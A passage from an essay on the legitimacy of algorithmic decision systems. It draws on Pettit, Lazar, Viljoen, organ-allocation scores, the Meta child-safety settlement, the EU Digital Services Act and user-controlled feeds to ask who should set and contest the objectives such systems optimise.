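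A weight that people choose in the abstract may not have the effect they expect. Suppose expected survival and urgency can each earn up to 25 points, but the candidates for a pair of lungs all have between 15 and 18 points for survival and between 2 and 20 for urgency. Urgency will largely decide who gets the lungs, even though the two weights are equal. Participants would have to see how actual candidates' points vary to know what they were endorsing, so the simulations were important.

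Candidates with type O blood can receive only type O lungs, which candidates with other blood types can also receive. After the new score began, type O candidates were less likely to get a transplant than the network had intended, so in September 2023 it changed the points for blood type. It could keep both the sum and the public's broad priorities, because the fault was in how the formula measured a disadvantage it was already supposed to correct.

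The problem with the blood type points was relatively easy to repair because blood type is scored separately. In the British score, age affects the predictions of two statistical models and interacts with other facts about the patient, so officials have no single number they could change to treat younger patients differently. A composite score also helps candidates see why they lost. An adult who narrowly loses to a child can find the 20 points that made the difference and argue that they are too many. If she accepts that children should have some priority and that the network chose the number fairly, she can regard the result as bad luck. A candidate with type O blood who lost in the summer of 2023 had a better reason to object, but the network corrected the points within about six months.

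## Who sets the objective and who can overturn it

On one view, whether a system serves a collective interest depends more on who controls it than on its formula. The American lung network could correct the points it gave for blood type because a committee had the authority to change the formula and outsiders could see its effects. If a private firm had run the same formula in secret, candidates with type O blood would have had the same chances that summer, but they would have depended on the firm to notice the problem and choose to fix it.

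Pettit gives a reason for this view in a footnote about robots. Other philosophers had taken the absurdity of putting a robot in power as evidence that freedom requires a popular will. Pettit agrees that a robot would not be enough, because somebody would have to install it and keep it in power, and that person would dominate everyone else unless their will was under popular control.

Suppose the mayor of the town with the bus timetables installs software that always picks the timetable that is best for the worst-off group. It picks B, and nobody complains. But next year she could tell it to maximise boardings instead, so the residents, like the slave with a kind master, keep B only as long as she lets them.

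The argument is harder to apply to software that nobody can change. If the mayor died and nobody else knew the password, no living person's will would keep the rule in place, yet the residents couldn't change it when the town's needs changed.

### The algorithmic city

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that even a system with no living designers would raise the question of whether it has a right to govern people. His "algorithmic city" is the network of social relations that pass through software, such as social media, search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots. These intermediaries monitor those relations and adjust them as they go.

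Lazar argues that ordinary law guides people's conduct from outside, while an intermediary such as Meta determines what people can do to one another at all. For example, a law against groping punishes people who do it but leaves them able to do it. In its virtual world, Meta gave avatars a boundary that other avatars cannot cross.

Customs and languages also shape what people can do, but nobody can change them overnight. A matchmaker can adapt to each client, but only to a few clients. A large platform can adapt to each of its many users, and the people who run it can change it quickly. Lazar gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg deciding to reduce the spread of divisive political posts in Facebook's feed. This makes a platform's power alarming, but somebody can be held responsible for it, which is not true of a custom.

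Lazar does not want to abolish this power, partly because people gain too much from the services and partly because somebody has to stop users from abusing one another. He thinks it needs three kinds of justification, for what the operator uses it for, how the operator uses it, and who has the right to use it. Good results provide only the first kind. To Lazar, Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, often seems to reach reasonable decisions through impeccable procedures. But he denies that it has the authority to govern, because Facebook alone decided to give it power. In his view, authority has to come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

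One might object that a newspaper editor also decides alone which letters to print, and nobody thinks readers should elect her. Lazar allows that a person can have sole authority within a domain that is properly theirs, so the disagreement is about whether a feed is such a domain. A small model railway forum plausibly is one. The case is much weaker for a platform through which a large part of a country finds its news and customers, because people it turns away can't go elsewhere as easily as an editor's rejected correspondents can.

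Lazar also describes two protections that law provides as a by-product. Lawmakers usually rely on people to obey without being forced, so they have to publish the rules, and people who object can break a rule openly and invite others to join them. Software can enforce a rule without publicity or voluntary obedience, so operators would have to build in these protections deliberately. Residents will know if their town bans leaflets about a bus strike, and can defy the ban, but they may never find out that a feed has stopped showing posts about the strike.

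Lazar and Pettit disagree about freedom. Pettit wants protection against anyone's power to interfere at will, while Lazar thinks nobody can eliminate the possibility of interference and cares about how likely it is. Lazar would therefore see a mayor who will almost certainly keep timetable B as less of a threat to freedom than Pettit would. But Lazar also values equal standing and collective self-determination, and the mayor undermines both by deciding alone, so the two philosophers reach much the same conclusion about her.

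### Interests that individual consent cannot represent

Operators often reply that users have agreed to their terms. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that relying on this consent overlooks what makes data valuable. Companies collect data about one person largely to learn about other people who resemble them. Data therefore create population-level interests that no individual can represent by agreeing or refusing.

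Suppose 15 of the 20 residents of a street let the bus company track their phones. The company learns that people there rarely own cars and will pay almost any fare, so it raises the fare. The five who refused pay it too. If one of the fifteen withdraws, data from the other fourteen still reveals the pattern. Individual refusals can also block a collective benefit. The same records might show that the street needs an evening bus, and residents who each refuse for good private reasons could together prevent the town from finding out.

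Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate. Individual consent still has a purpose, since a resident may want to keep her clinic visits private whatever her neighbours decide. Viljoen's argument does not settle which population should decide when, for example, the residents of one street disagree with the rest of the town about a fare.

Tallent (2025) argues more broadly in *Rousseau’s “General Will” and AI* that AI threatens citizens' ability to form a shared will at all. He identifies four dangers: companies privatise public debate, services individualise what people do, personal and collective will erodes, and technology may become despotic. The first two describe current feeds fairly well, since a company owns the forum and gives everyone a separate list of posts. The evidence for the third is mixed, since X's algorithm shifted some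 political views but not party allegiance in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

Tallent proposes education and media coverage to help people form a general will about AI, and platforms for public participation where they can express it. Tallent also proposes a renewed social contract in which the public takes part in choices about the technology. Such participation matters only if it comes with powers that require somebody to act on it.

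### Setting the objective and its limits

The most direct way to restrain the mayor is to let the residents or their elected council choose the objective. She would need their agreement to switch to boardings. But someone else would still decide how to measure the objective. NHS Blood and Transplant had a clear public purpose for its liver score, and the trouble with younger patients arose because the score counted only five years of survival.

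A mandate also doesn't fully determine how a system will interpret it. Lazar points out that the first list of principles for Anthropic's chatbot Claude combined parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service and did not rank them, so the model did much of the weighing. If the public wrote such a list, it would also leave much of the weighing to the model.

Private operators can also challenge a mandate in court. After California's legislature restricted personalised feeds for minors, Meta asked a federal court to block the law in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). Nine months later, Meta accepted other limits in an agreement with American states. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), a coalition of 51 attorneys general had alleged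 that Meta designed harmful features on Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use.

Meta and 29 states filed a *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) on 26 August, and Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* reports that the judge approved the settlement the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay about 12.2 billion dollars over ten years, or up to 17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, such as other platforms making similar commitments. The terms divide control among several parties.

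| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How long a teenager can use the apps | The settlement sets two hours a day, and only a parent can lift the limit |
| Whether a teenager's feed is personalised or chronological | The teenager, unless a parent decides |
| What the personalised feed ranks posts for | Meta |
| Whether Meta is complying | An auditor chosen by Meta and a committee of states |
| Whether to take Meta back to court | The attorneys general |

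The time limit is a hard constraint, so Meta cannot trade it for more engagement. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) claims that Meta must rebuild core parts of both apps around the safety of young users. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp objects that Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising and so sells young people's attention.

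Both descriptions can be accurate, because a constraint limits an objective without replacing it. Suppose three teenagers would use the apps for 30, 90 and 180 minutes a day. A two-hour limit cuts their total from 300 minutes to 240. If Meta then makes the feed so absorbing that the first two would stay twice as long, the first uses it for 60 minutes, the second reaches the 120-minute limit, and the total returns to 300. The limit still protects the heaviest user, which may matter most if harm rises steeply with use. But it gives Meta no reason to care whether the other two benefit from the extra time.

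An operator can also report several measures instead of one. If the town published the benefit to each group alongside the number of boardings, nobody could present timetable C as a success for everyone. Somebody would still have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted, and if the mayor made that decision alone, she would keep most of her discretion.

Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers worry the states obtained concessions that the Constitution would have prevented a law or court order from imposing. People who fear government control of speech have reason to dislike this, and so do people who want public control, because lawyers for the two sides negotiated the terms. Most American attorneys general are elected, which gives the terms some democratic backing, but no legislature debated them.

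### Reasons, appeals and collective challenges

A person who loses under a rule needs to know the rule before she can dispute it. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, describe the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in 2013. Before sentencing him, the judge ordered a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The company that made COMPAS treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the facts about himself but not how the software had weighed them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016 but required future reports to include warnings about the tool's limits.

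The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms more recourse than Loomis had. Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems, give reasons when they remove or demote a user's post, and handle complaints. Users can take unresolved disputes to a certified body outside the company. These duties help a user whose post a platform has demoted by mistake, but they do little for someone who thinks the rule itself is bad, because the platform can accurately give "we rank posts by how many replies we expect" as its reason.

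Individual appeals have the same limit. Each of the ten residents whom timetable A leaves without a useful bus could appeal, and an official could truthfully reply that the software had applied the rule correctly. To change the outcome, they would have to challenge the rule together. Contestation in this fuller sense usually requires an organisation that can afford lawyers and knows where to look for evidence.

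The states' case against Meta was a challenge of this kind. Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* reports that an internal document revealed at trial showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature Instagram's head had promoted in public. A teenager complaining about her own feed probably could not have obtained that figure. However, young users now depend on the states to enforce the judgment, because according to Hunton it gives private individuals no right to sue over breaches.

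The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Users could choose such a feed on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps kept returning them to the personalised one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect the choice. The ruling applied to users throughout the Netherlands, and the group did not have to show that Meta had wronged any particular user.

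Besides providing for individual complaints, the Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union to assess the "systemic risks" of their services each year, including risks to elections, public debate, public health and children, and then reduce them. This duty concerns effects on a population, which an engagement score does not measure. But each platform carries out its own assessment, and the European Commission has to show that an assessment was inadequate.

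Enforcement has been easier where the duty is specific. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned the objective used to rank posts in the feed. The Commission came closer to that question in February 2026 with its preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. TikTok can still answer the accusation, which does not set a different objective for the recommender.

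### Audit and ownership

Outsiders also cannot tell whether an operator does what it claims, a weakness that independent audits address. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an audit every year. The auditor under the American settlement will have "expansive access to information and resources" and can communicate directly with the attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Mondaq points to a separate order against false or misleading safety statements, which lets the states act on one without proving a new breach of consumer law.

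An auditor of this kind could have reported how few teenagers used "Take a Break" while Meta was still promoting it. But auditors check conduct against a standard, and if that standard doesn't cover the feed's ranking objective, a company can pass every audit and keep maximising the same number. The public will also see less than the states do, since Hunton describes public summaries alongside the auditor's reports. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the audits will last five years, half as long as the payments.

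Public or cooperative ownership changes more, because the owners can replace the objective. A town-owned bus company has no shareholders who gain from extra boardings. If its members can also set its aims, and change them when a rule stops working, the company comes closer to being a group agent with the town's interest as its own.

Public or cooperative ownership does not guarantee that the people affected by a system can change its objective. Managers of a public body can be as hard to influence as shareholders. Patients waited more than five years for changes that NHS Blood and Transplant, a public body, had agreed to make. A cooperative serves its members, and if only passengers can join, villagers who live beside the road have no vote on the traffic. Even if every resident were a member, the same majority could win every vote.

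### Control over one's own feed

Letting every user choose an objective may seem simpler. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, September 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky. Renée DiResta and Jonathan Stray helped build the feed, which more than 60,000 people use daily. A panel shows the ranking steps in order, with a slider for each choice.

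A MySky user can, for example, draw 30% of posts from accounts she follows and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others, so she has to set priorities. Other sliders determine how much the ranking favours constructive posts, political posts, and posts she is likely to react to. MySky's makers, who do not claim to have found the right values for an algorithm, argue that every algorithm has values and that users should be able to see and change them.

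This gives users more control. A user whose feed makes her angry can change it without guessing which posts to ignore. She also does not have to persuade a majority, which suits matters of taste.

But each person's choice affects other people. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, an engaging feed gives its reader 2 units of benefit a day but takes 0.05 units from every resident, because angry posts spread further and neighbours trust one another less. If everybody chooses the engaging setting, each resident gains 2 units and loses 5. A resident who switches to the constructive setting alone gives up 2 units and gets back 0.05. Everyone therefore has a reason to keep the engaging setting, although everyone would be 3 units better off if they all switched.

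The numbers are invented, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found a similar pattern in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). American college students wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram while others at their college stayed, but on average they would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A slider lets each student choose how to use the app, but getting everyone to leave would take a joint decision.

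Users of a personal feed also cannot control how other users' settings affect what people write. A politician who wants attention will write for the settings most voters use, and a reader with unusual settings can only select from what people have posted. The makers of the feed still decide what the sliders measure, including what counts as constructive. People who never open the app have no slider at all, even if the feed affects an election they vote in.

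According to EPIC, the settlement lets teenagers switch to a chronological feed and lets parents make it the default. This feed removes the company's predictions, but DiResta and Kramer point out that chronological feeds give most attention to whoever posts most often, an effect that teenagers who switch did not choose. Experience with "Take a Break" also suggests that most teenagers will leave the personalised feed on, whether or not they are content with it.

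### Objections to public control

Giving the public more control also creates new ways to abuse that control. A government that can set a feed's objective can tell the operator to demote its critics, and an industry with more at stake than anyone else can come to dominate its regulator. Pettit's answer is the old republican idea of a mixed constitution, in which several bodies share power and have to justify themselves to one another. The settlement has some of this structure, since a court, an auditor and dozens of attorneys general from both parties would all have to fail for a serious breach to go unanswered. Dividing power this way also makes mistakes slower to correct.

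Most people will not take part in running a timetable or a feed, and those who do may be unusual, like the organised parents in Boston or the small share of people who accept invitations to citizens' assemblies. A power to object may still restrain officials even if people rarely use it, just as few passengers need to complain about a bus company that fears complaints. But this works only if the people most likely to lose are able to object, and the ten residents without a bus may find it hardest to get to the meeting.

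Majorities are a more serious worry, because elections alone do not protect a permanent minority such as the ten residents. Pettit thinks a purely electoral system would also let an elite exploit everyone else. James Madison called such a system an "elective despotism". Public control over a ranking formula would endanger an unpopular religious group if most users wanted to see less of that group. Some limits therefore have to be hard for the majority to change, so the public's control cannot be complete. Courts can enforce these limits, but someone also has to choose the judges.

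For a global platform, it is unclear who the majority is. The Digital Services Act applies in the European Union, and the settlement applies in the participating American states. Florida did not join the settlement and plans to go to trial. Posts can cross these borders, so rules made in one place partly affect people in others.

Finally, one could argue that competition protects people better than politics, because a user who dislikes a feed can leave without winning a vote or hiring a lawyer. Pettit doubts that incentives are enough, because a company that treats its users well only to keep them can still treat them badly when that is more profitable. But he accepts that people are free of domination once interfering with them carries a heavy enough penalty, so the threat of losing users could in principle protect them.

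A user's threat to leave a platform is weak when leaving means losing touch with everyone who stays. Open protocols can reduce that loss. MySky's users, for example, can change who ranks their posts and keep their contacts on Bluesky. A company would have less power over each of its users if they could all do this.

Exit is less useful when people share an interest that conflicts with what each of them will choose. In its announcement of the settlement, Meta (2026) argued that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The argument is sound, although Meta has an obvious interest in burdening its rivals. If one app stops teenagers after two hours, they can spend a third hour on another. The settlement accounts for this, and NPR reports that its daily limit will fall from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar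 terms. A company that moved to one hour alone would be at a competitive disadvantage.

Some systems have no competitors. A patient who needs a liver cannot transfer her place in the queue to another national service, and a town has only one bus timetable at a time. People who can't leave a system have to rely on being able to change the rule it follows.
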